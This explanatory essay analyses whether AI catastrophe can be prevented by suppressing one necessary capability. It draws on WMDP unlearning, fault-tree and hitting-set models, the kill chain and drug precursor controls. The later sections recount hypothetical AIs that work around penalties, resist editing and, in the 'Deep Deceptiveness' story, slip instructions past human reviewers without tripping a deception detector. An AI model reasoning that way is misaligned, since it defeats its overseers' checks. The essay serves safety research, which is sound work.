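# Preventing AI catastrophe by suppressing one necessary capability

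## The idea of removing one necessary ingredient

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe either a person using an AI system to do enormous harm, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon, or people permanently losing control of an AI system. Both require several things at once. The attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to release the weapon, as well as knowledge. The AI system needs to make long plans, hide them and find computers to run on. Several safety strategies start from this observation, because removing any one of the requirements seems enough to prevent the catastrophe.

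An *ingredient* is any capability, resource or permission that a catastrophe requires, and a *route* is a set of ingredients that would together be enough to cause it. *Suppression* means deliberately removing, weakening or withholding an ingredient. A *substitute* is a skill, tool, model or person that does the suppressed ingredient's job instead.

### The argument in four steps

1. A catastrophe needs ingredients A, B and C together.
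2. Each of the three is necessary.
3. Developers suppress B.
4. With B gone, the route no longer leads to the catastrophe.

The logic is fine, and it survives uncertainty. The probability that all three ingredients are present can't exceed the probability that B is present:

P(A and B and C) ≤ P(B)

If one route to catastrophe requires A, B and C, a developer who reduces the chance of B to 1 in 1,000 caps the risk from that route at 1 in 1,000, even without knowing anything about A or C. But B may be unnecessary for a route nobody has thought of, so suppressing it is enough only if every route requires it. B must also stay suppressed, which depends on both engineering and what other people do.

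Developers write threat models in roughly this form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document for its July 2026 model Claude Opus 5, includes one about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It has three conditions: people rely heavily on the system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously toward goals and to conceal those actions from oversight. Where all three hold, Anthropic considers it plausible that the system could act in ways that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

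Anthropic claims that the three conditions together are enough to make harm plausible. Step 2 depends on a different claim, that harm can't happen if any one of them is missing. Access, for example, may not be necessary, because an AI system with none of its own might persuade an employee who has it to help. Anthropic also doesn't base its case on having suppressed any of the three. It accepts that the threat model applies to Opus 5, and it judges the risk to be very low by comparing the model with earlier ones, having found no new worrying tendencies and nothing in the model's covert abilities that lowered its confidence.

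The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, comes closer to step 2. It names three factors that would all need to be present for loss of control: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Each is necessary more or less by definition, but an engineer can't delete something as vague as "sufficient capabilities." The report lists seven more specific capabilities, including deception, persuasion, situational awareness and a system's ability to make working copies of itself. It acknowledges that the list is partial, and the experts disagree about which combination, at what level, loss of control would require.

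Tests have not yet settled which capabilities are necessary either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats tests of self-replication or resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such tests, gives a rating of "weak plausibility" and attributes the weakness to immature evaluation science, not to low risk. A developer who wants to suppress a necessary capability therefore has no settled list to choose from.

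### Why developers like it

The first attraction is that one success is enough, whereas most safeguards have to work every time. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests needs it to refuse every phrasing an attacker can invent, and attackers keep finding phrasings that work, called *jailbreaks*. If the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, a jailbreak gets the attacker very little. EleutherAI gives an example in *Deep Ignorance*, a post about its research on open models: a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a question on the subject.

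The second attraction is that the rest of the model stays useful. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology is harmless and worth keeping, expert material such as techniques for reconstructing viruses is more hazardous, and instructions for a weapon are the material everyone wants removed. They propose removing the middle level, so that the model can't help someone reach the weapon but keeps its general biology. They expect this to work better in some fields than in others. Removing the history of bioweapons programmes from a model would do little to hinder people working on countermeasures. In cybersecurity, most knowledge is useful to attackers and defenders alike, so they suggest giving the public the reduced model and letting vetted professionals use the full one.

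Suppressing a capability could also make it easier for a developer to show that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind might argue that a system is safe, and one kind of argument uses tests to show that the system can't cause the harm. Without that argument, the developer has to show that the safeguards around a dangerous capability will hold under attack, which is harder. But the same researchers wrote in April 2025 that removing a dangerous capability entirely, though ideal, had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage too many legitimate uses.

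### Stunting, the early version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea before today's language models existed, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of keeping a very powerful AI safe into two groups: motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. One form of capability control is *stunting*, which restricts the AI's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or feeding it facts from a single narrow field.

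Bostrom had reservations about stunting an AI, and they still hold up. The best known is a dilemma described in a chapter summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI that is stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software, but one that is stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome the handicap. Restricting its information doesn't obviously help, because even a narrow body of data may reveal a lot about the wider world. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that has read only about peptide chemistry. From those texts it might work out what instruments human scientists own, how they make them and what sort of society pays for the research. It might learn still more by examining its own design, or by pure deduction.

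It is debatable how much of this applies to existing systems, because Bostrom had in mind a reasoner far beyond any human, and the peptide example depends on that. His other worry applies even without superintelligence: a heavily stunted AI is safe, but somebody else can build one that isn't stunted. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, argues that stunting and similar methods seem only to delay the problem, since the controlled AI will be overtaken as soon as someone is less careful. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a limited AI could still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable position. Bostrom kept stunting as an auxiliary method during development, to slow a system's gains and test it at reduced strength, but he thought it imprudent to make information deprivation the main check.

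### Knowledge, autonomy, tools

Present-day proposals fall into three families, according to what they suppress.

Some approaches target a model's knowledge. EleutherAI and its partners, for instance, deleted documents about biological hazards from a model's training text before training began, so that the model would never learn the material.

Others target autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one, which is separate from both generality and intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes work on separating agency from prediction among its research directions. Researchers hope to build a system that can forecast the effects of an action but has no tendency to take it.

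The third family leaves the model unchanged and withholds tools, access or permissions. The same experts compare an AI system with access to cloud computing to a customer-service chatbot. The first has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere, while the chatbot has neither, however capable its model is. They also warn that companies may face pressure to loosen such limits when they are costly or slow to develop.

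### Who looks for the substitute

Whether suppression works depends a good deal on who is trying to get around it. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by which party is the adversary. In *misuse*, a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent; active loss of control is one form of this.

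When a capability is suppressed, the person looks for a substitute in a misuse case, and the AI system does in a loss-of-control case. A person whose chatbot lacks knowledge of virology can open a textbook, try another company's model or find a virologist, and the developer controls none of these. An AI system has to search using whatever abilities and access the developer left it. Suppression is therefore more promising against loss of control, but the result is also harder to predict, because the system may be better at finding substitutes than the people who tested it.

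Misuse and misalignment can occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), making an AI less agentic lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse, because a passive system won't resist a bad instruction, while one with its own aims might. The paper adds that an agentic system may not resist either, so the trade-off is only a tendency. Still, a developer who suppresses autonomy only to prevent loss of control could be helping a human attacker.

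### How developers train and release models

A language model is a very large network of simple processing units. Training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In *fine-tuning*, they take a trained model and train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images.

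Pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Anyone with access to a model's weights can therefore restore a suppressed capability by fine-tuning, without repeating the pretraining.

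*Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an *open-weight* model as one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and freely modify. With a *hosted* or closed model, the weights stay on the company's machines. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes how such a model is used: the user sends in text, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes back.

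That hidden procedure can include *safety classifiers*, separate programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful and block it above some threshold. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time on Opus 5 to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A classifier leaves the capability in the model and filters access to it. This works on a hosted service, where every request passes through the company's computers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the classifier out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes reliable defences for open-weight models as less well studied and exposed to a larger range of attacks. This is why there is interest in removing the knowledge from the weights themselves.

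### What WMDP measures

Researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, to test whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model. Li and colleagues built it for more than $200,000. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Their paper describes 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026) counts 3,668 in the released set, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Ordinary models do well on the biology questions, with four openly released models scoring between 78% and 86% in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

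The name includes "proxy" because the questions cover the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and topics close to it. A public exam on how to build weapons would itself help people build them. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and the team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a particular knowledge or skill). This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the more sensitive ones, but it can't show that either set measures the ability to do harm, because both test only whether a model can answer questions.

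Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They also address the objection that the bottleneck for a bioweapon is reagents and equipment rather than knowledge. They answer in part that some knowledge, such as where the screening of DNA orders is weak, eases the other bottlenecks. If so, the ingredients are not independent, and a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of another.

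*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the full paper behind EleutherAI's post, also tested the multiple-choice format by showing three models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 biology items, nearly a third, presumably from patterns in how the options were written. The researchers dropped those items and kept the other 868 as a stricter version of the test.

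A low score also needs careful interpretation when someone has altered the model to produce it, because a model trained to fail virology questions can get the same score as one that never learned virology. To check for this, Li and colleagues looked inside their altered models for traces of the missing answers. They found almost none, but further fine-tuning on cybersecurity text brought the cybersecurity score back up.

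## When removing one ingredient blocks every route

Even a perfectly reliable WMDP score would show only that the model lacks one ingredient. Whether that prevents a catastrophe depends on how many routes to it there are and what each one needs.

Write each route as a set of ingredients, R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ. Removing one ingredient x is enough exactly when x belongs to all of them:

x ∈ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

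When the routes have no ingredient in common, a developer has to remove more than one. A *blocking set* contains at least one ingredient from each route, so removing the whole set leaves no route complete. Suppressing one necessary capability depends on there being a blocking set with only one member.

### Fault trees and hitting sets

Safety engineers have used this structure for decades. A *fault tree* starts from an accident, the "top event", and traces it back to the basic failures that could cause it. Two kinds of gate connect the events. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, an AND gate requires all of its inputs to happen, and an OR gate requires only one. Engineers then look for the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the accident.

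The name "cut set" is confusing, because a cut set causes the accident and doesn't cut anything off. If the top event is an AI catastrophe, the minimal cut sets are the routes to it, with every unnecessary step removed. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure, and engineers get rid of those by adding redundancy, so that several parts have to fail at once. Someone who wants to stop a catastrophe by removing one ingredient is hoping that the catastrophe itself has a single point of failure, but a substitute for that ingredient would give the catastrophe redundancy.

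According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US nuclear regulator's 1981 handbook became the leading technical guide to fault trees. NASA had given up on such calculations after one produced an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and returned to them only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

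AI researchers have borrowed some of this. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled the pathways for use in risk and decision analysis. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the literature on catastrophic AI risk identifies actors, capabilities and pathways, yet is still hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritise.

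Computer scientists call the search for the smallest blocking set the *hitting set* problem. Given a finite set of items, a collection of its subsets and a number K, the task is to decide whether K or fewer items can include at least one from every subset. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing show that defenders of computer networks face an equivalent problem. Their *attack graph* maps every sequence of steps by which an intruder could reach a goal. They prove that removing a set of steps stops the intruder if and only if the set contains at least one step from every combination that would reach the goal.

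One test of this used a small network with two target machines and four possible attack steps, where the intruder wants full control of the machine that runs a database. A program checked every state the network could reach, which proved that removing any one of three steps stops the intruder. Without the fourth, a flaw in a remote login service, the intruder can still get in but sets off an alarm on the way.

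Larger attack graphs quickly make the problem harder. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four attack steps and some extra vulnerabilities, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Finding the smallest blocking set is NP-complete, which means nobody has a method that is fast on every large case. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the step that appears in the most remaining routes until none are left, does fairly well. The set it finds is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the size of the smallest one, where d is the largest number of routes that share a step. If d is 10, that factor is about 2.9. In *Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks*, Al Ghazo and Kumar later automated the search for blocking sets in industrial control systems, whose operators often can't fix every flaw at once.

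The obstacle for AI is the lack of a list of routes, not computing time. With a dozen ingredients, a laptop could try every combination in a moment. Jha and colleagues can prove that their graph leaves out no attack, but only because they have a complete formal model of the network, and the proof covers only attacks that are possible in that model. Nobody has such a model of AI catastrophe, and a system that plans well might find routes nobody listed.

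### Three routes and a human director

Take three imaginary routes:

| Route | Ingredients | The same route with a human director |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expert knowledge, planning, network access | expert knowledge, human director, network access |
| 2 | expert knowledge, planning, persuasion | expert knowledge, human director, persuasion |
| 3 | planning, network access, human accomplice | human director, network access, human accomplice |

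Start with the middle column. Planning is in all three routes and nothing else is, so a developer who removes the AI's planning blocks everything. It's easy to see why if the routes are written as one expression, because planning factors out:

planning AND [(knowledge AND network access) OR (knowledge AND persuasion) OR (network access AND accomplice)]

Now suppose that a person can do the planning instead, by telling the AI what to do at each step. Each route then has a second version, shown in the right-hand column, which makes six routes to block, and no ingredient is in all six. In the expression, "planning" becomes "(planning OR human director)" and the rest stays the same. The job of planning must still be done, but either the AI or a person can do it, so no single ingredient is necessary for it. People who argue that a capability is necessary often show only that the job is necessary,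 without showing that the job requires that capability.

The smallest blocking sets now have two members, and there are four of them:

- planning and the human director
- knowledge and network access
- knowledge and the accomplice
- network access and persuasion

The greedy method also finds one of these, because knowledge and network access each appear in four of the six routes, and removing either leaves only two.

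A developer can't use all four pairs. No company can rid the world of people willing to direct an AI system or act as its accomplice, which rules out the pairs that include a person. That leaves knowledge with network access, and network access with persuasion. Neither pair includes planning, which had seemed the obvious target. If a textbook or another company's model can supply the knowledge, the first pair fails too, leaving only network access with persuasion.

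One measure can remove two ingredients. Jha and colleagues distinguish attack steps from the measures that remove them, since one measure may remove several steps. For example, running a model on an isolated machine removes its network access and most of its chances to persuade anyone, though it could still persuade the people who operate the machine.

### Suppression that only partly works

So far we have treated each ingredient as either present or absent. Real suppression usually makes an ingredient less available without removing it, so we need to model its availability with probabilities.

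Suppose everything a single route needs besides the target capability is in place with probability 0.5, independently of the target. If the target is available with probability 0.9 before suppression, the risk is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If suppression cuts the target's availability to 0.05, the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, an eighteenfold reduction that few safety measures could match.

Now suppose there is a substitute that is available 40% of the time, independently of everything else. The job goes undone only if the target and the substitute are both missing. Before suppression, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the job gets done with probability 0.94 and the risk is 0.47. After suppression, the chance is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the job gets done with probability 0.43 and the risk is 0.215. The suppression works just as well on its target as before, but it now reduces the risk only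 about 2.2-fold.

In general, if q is the probability that the other ingredients are in place, p the availability of the target and s that of the substitute:

risk = q × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)]

With q at 0.5, and p falling from 0.9 to 0.05 as before, the benefit depends heavily on s:

| Substitute available | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.45 | 0.025 | 18-fold |
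| 10% of the time | 0.455 | 0.0725 | 6.3-fold |
| 40% of the time | 0.47 | 0.215 | 2.2-fold |
| 80% of the time | 0.49 | 0.405 | 1.2-fold |

Better suppression doesn't help much once a decent substitute exists. In the 40% case, removing the target completely would lower the risk only from 0.215 to 0.2, while halving the substitute's availability would lower it to 0.12. A developer in that position should probably stop perfecting the suppression and try to make the substitute less available, if it has any influence over that.

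The calculation treats the target and the substitute as independent, but they may well not be. People look for a substitute because the target is missing. If a substitute turns up 40% of the time when nobody is looking for one and 80% of the time when somebody is, suppression lowers the risk from 0.47 to 0.405, a fall of about 14%. Suppressing the target can also make the substitute less likely. For example, deleting virology papers from a model's training text might weaken the model's ability to work out the same facts from neighbouring fields. Suppression would then lower the risk by more than the table shows.

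### When general capability rises

A more capable model tends to be better at many things, including skills that can substitute for one another. If it lacks a piece of expert knowledge, it may be better than a weaker model at deriving that knowledge, looking it up or persuading an expert to supply it. The other ingredients also become easier to obtain.

Suppose that a new generation of models raises the availability of the substitute from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance that the other ingredients are in place from 0.5 to 0.8, while suppression holds the target at 0.05. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65, which is higher than the 0.47 the developer faced with the older model before suppressing anything. The suppression still works, so a test of the target would give the same reassuring score as before.

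The numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. A developer who relies on suppression has to repeat the analysis for each stronger model and test for substitutes as well as for the suppressed capability. A low score on a test like WMDP gives the same assurance about a new model as about its predecessor only if substitutes are still as scarce.

### Delay and prevention

Suppression may postpone a catastrophe without preventing it, because people may eventually restore the suppressed capability or find a substitute. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone does either. The route then has about a 33% chance of staying blocked for five years and an 11% chance for ten. Halving the yearly chance to 10% raises the ten-year figure to 35%, but the route will still reopen eventually if the yearly chance stays constant. Lasting prevention requires the yearly chance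 to shrink towards zero, for example because the ingredient has no substitute and nobody can make more of it.

Delay can still be very valuable if people use the time to make another ingredient scarcer before the suppressed one returns. They could stockpile vaccines, tighten the screening of DNA orders or learn to monitor AI systems better. Without such a plan, a developer who delays a capability by five years will then face the same route to catastrophe, and the models will probably be better by then.

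How long suppression lasts, and what people do to get around it, are things one can study outside AI.

### The kill chain

In US military doctrine a *kill chain* is the sequence of steps for attacking a target, from finding it to assessing the damage. Planners call it a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), applied the idea to computer intrusions. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose networks attracted well-funded attackers who kept coming back for years. They divided an intrusion into seven phases:

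1. researching the target
2. building a malicious file
3. delivering it
4. exploiting a flaw so that it runs
5. installing a backdoor
6. opening a channel to control the backdoor from outside
7. acting on the goal, usually by stealing data

The attacker has to get through all seven, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." This is the argument for suppressing one necessary ingredient, applied to a different kind of attack.

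Their case study is less simple than the slogan. On March 3, 2009, the company's security team caught an email about an aerospace conference, sent to five people, with an attached PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software. Adobe had acknowledged the flaw in February but did not patch it until March 10. A second email came on March 4 with a new subject and new recipients, but the same sender address and exploit. A third arrived on March 23 from a new sender, with a PowerPoint file that exploited a different flaw, which neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about.

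Fixing the PDF flaw alone would not have stopped the third email. Every intrusion needs an exploit, but not that particular one, just as the three imaginary routes all need planning but don't need the AI to do it. Lockheed Martin's team stopped the third attempt because the attackers sent the email through the same internet address as the second one and used the same backdoor as in both earlier attempts.

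Blocking one step of an attack stops only that attempt, and attackers make many. If a block works 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Hutchins and colleagues recognise this and recommend defences at as many phases as possible, updated after every attempt, so that an attacker has to change everything at once to get through. They expect this to work if defenders adapt faster than attackers do.

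This is one successful defence, described by the team that carried it out, so we can't infer from it how often a single mitigation is enough. The method also depends on having failed attacks to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team could study the emails of March 3 and 4 before the attack on March 23. Someone guarding against a catastrophe that only has to happen once may have no failed attempts to study.

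### Methamphetamine precursors

Drug control offers much more evidence. Making methamphetamine usually requires ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, point out that producing these chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so a few manufacturers supply nearly everyone. In theory, this makes the chemicals an excellent target for control.

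In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and drug arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

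That was one of the better results. In *It's hard to change a market*, the computer-security writer Adam Shostack quotes the study's conclusion that this may have been the US drug agency's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. According to the study, the success came from a highly concentrated supply of inputs and would probably not be easy to repeat for drugs whose sources are more spread out.

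Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions to control drug precursors, most of them in the United States and most aimed at methamphetamine. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Some of the failures targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, or small laboratories that made little difference to the market. In others, suppliers found new sources or routes.

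US federal law repeatedly failed in that last way. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but left out processed forms such as tablets. Later laws covered ephedrine tablets and then larger sales of other products, with an exception for blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues write that producers switched each time to whatever was still unregulated, and that many eventually bought cold medicine.

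Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of those medicines too. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that acted at different times and estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But they found no rise in the drug's price and no change in consumption, as measured by drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals. Someone who tested only the ingredient would have judged the laws a success despite these results.

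*Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) shows that the missing supply came from Mexico. Giommoni and colleagues report its estimates that the controls raised domestic production costs by 114% to 190%, but that imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect on prices. This is roughly the 2.2-fold case from the arithmetic above, in which a substitute cancels most of the benefit of strong suppression.

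The effects of a control also seem to last longer when producers have fewer substitutes. Effects on methamphetamine usually faded within two years, and Giommoni and colleagues suggest this is because producers can change their recipe or move their operations. Heroin and cocaine production is less flexible. A 1989 US law covering a chemical used to make heroin raised its price by 93%, and the disruption lasted two to five years.

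The same 1989 law also controlled potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use. Cocaine prices rose by 36%, but the effects lasted only one to two years. In the early 2000s, US production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, surged. After the government regulated that too in 2006, cocaine prices doubled and the share of Americans who reported using cocaine in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery for at least seven years. Controlling both chemicals apparently had a larger and longer-lasting effect than controlling potassium permanganate alone.

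This is what the blocking-set model would predict, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The 2006 finding comes only from studies of the United States. Giommoni and colleagues call for checks in other countries, since a real shortage in South America should have shown up wherever people buy cocaine. They also judge that 7 of the 26 studies had a high risk that something other than the intervention affected the results.

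Producers are still adapting. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), describes traffickers relying more on a different family of chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After some of those came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that the benefits of precursor controls probably outweighed the burden at first, but that producers' adjustments made the controls less effective while people with colds still faced the restrictions. Similarly, if an AI developer removes useful biology from a model, researchers could still be doing without it long after attackers have found it elsewhere.

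The drug cases make temporary suppression look more useful than it would be against a one-off catastrophe, because methamphetamine does harm continuously. Eighteen months of shortage kept many people out of hospital even though the market recovered, but delaying a catastrophe by eighteen months would not reduce the damage it does when it happens.

### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons come closest to the ideal case. Every known design for a nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and no skill, tool or accomplice can replace it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that a bomb needs, so a country has to enrich it in a specialised plant, or produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. These facilities are expensive and difficult to hide, and inspectors can weigh and count what passes through them.

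Even so, control of the material has only delayed some governments. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan and North Korea built their own production plants. In the terms used above, the ingredient had no substitute, but a determined state with years to spend and a large budget could recover it.

Terrorist groups don't have those resources, and none is known to have built a nuclear explosive. It is hard to say how much of this is due to control of the material, because a bomb also takes engineering skill, money and secrecy, and few groups have seriously tried to build one. But the material is the ingredient governments can most easily guard, and a group that obtained some would have only that quantity to work with. Dangerous knowledge in a language model is harder to contain, because anyone who obtains the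 model's weights can copy them as many times as they like.

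## Arguments about AI that looks for another way

People found the substitutes for methamphetamine precursors. In a loss-of-control case, the AI system itself would have to find the substitute, and several writers on AI safety argue that a capable enough system nearly always would. They rely mostly on thought experiments, so their conclusions depend heavily on what each one assumes about the system.

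### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known version of the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. Suppose an AI picks the option that best serves some goal, X. Its programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty that rules it out. The AI then picks the best remaining option. Options similar to X tend to serve the goal for the same reasons, so the new choice is often a close variant of X that the penalty just fails to cover.

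Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it plans research into a new one. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do that, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and it finds that it can alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

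The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or searches in some similar way, so its reasons for choosing X also apply to X's neighbours. Second, X has too many neighbours for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, programmers can check all nine squares and be sure that no other square works like the centre, but they can't check every option in chemistry. Third, the programmers can't define exactly what they want. Nobody can list every good move in chess, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because its programmers can define checkmate.

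Looking for another way doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The methamphetamine producers did it when they moved from bulk powder to tablets to cold medicine, and Arbital also cites people who respond to a new law by finding something that barely complies with it. In the story, superhuman ability matters only at the end, when the AI can resist editing. Until then, the programmers catch every plan before the AI carries it out.

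Yudkowsky was writing about penalties, and removing an ability rules out more than a penalty does. A penalty for heroin rules out one option and leaves all the neighbouring ones. An AI that knows no pharmacology loses heroin, cocaine and the new drug as options, although it could still pay someone who does know pharmacology. Suppression therefore pushes the nearest remaining option further away, but not necessarily far enough. Yudkowsky preferred to let the AI use only strategies that people have approved. That would rule out bad options nobody has thought of, but presumably many good ones too.

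Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that he didn't expect anyone to build an AI that maximises something minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed." He read the argument as a case against giving AI systems explicit goals. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI would pick the best option from a huge range. He expected it would, even in the designs Christiano favoured, which act on human approval. Today's language models have no written-out goal like "human happiness", but developers reward many of them for getting results. An agent that responds to a failed attempt by trying something similar is already doing the kind of search the argument depends on.

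### Deep Deceptiveness

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares applied a similar argument to an AI's own thoughts. Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it now shuts down any line of thought that starts to look deceptive. The story then goes as follows:

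1. The AI prepares a longer set of instructions than it has ever sent. It checks them for problems and finds that long instructions tend to cause delays at the laboratory.
2. The delays happen because the operators stop to read long instructions, and they often reject them. The AI doesn't know this. Its developers kept rejections out of its memory as a safety measure, and their training stops it from thinking about the reviewers. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.
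3. It investigates the delays as it would any other obstacle. They turn out to depend on how novel the instructions are, and on the kind of questions the operators asked that day. Here its thoughts come too close to deception and stop.
4. A part of the AI that looks out for stalled work tries a standard trick. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links, a format the AI uses for strategy games and for routing traffic through computer networks. Some of the points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one checks the AI's work.
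5. A brute-force search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen smaller requests first.

The AI now has a plan for getting its instructions past the reviewers. Its deception detector didn't go off because it was never required to work on abstract networks, and extending it to cover them might damage the AI's ability to play games or route traffic. The AI then translates the solution back into ordinary terms, finds no gap in its knowledge that would explain why it got stuck, and starts treating the blocked thoughts as a fault to fix.

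In this case, developers suppress deceptive planning, but the AI can replace it by combining skills that are harmless separately. Developers can't remove those skills, since an AI that never looks at a problem from a different angle won't be much use for research. Soares attributes the difficulty to the AI's situation, in which getting around the operators really would help with its task, and a good general problem-solver finds out what helps. He sees two solutions. Developers could change the situation so that deception wouldn't help, or they could make sure the AI never combines its thoughts in that way, which he thinks would take far more understanding of its reasoning than people expect to need.

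Soares calls his story fanciful and doesn't expect any real AI to reason like this, but he argues that however an AI organises its thoughts, it will have some comparable weakness. One invented example isn't much support for a claim about every possible design. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the nearest workaround would be a translation into networks "instead of something far more mundane", and Soares agreed this was a fair question. If a mundane workaround exists, such as splitting the instructions into several short messages, the problem could arise with quite ordinary systems, and the operators could anticipate it more easily.

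One commenter objected that the imaginary AI applies all its intelligence to biology and none to honesty. If it also wanted to be honest, it would search its own plans for subtle deceptions and take them out. To show that two competing aims can coexist, the commenter described an agent that maximises

log(A) + log(B)

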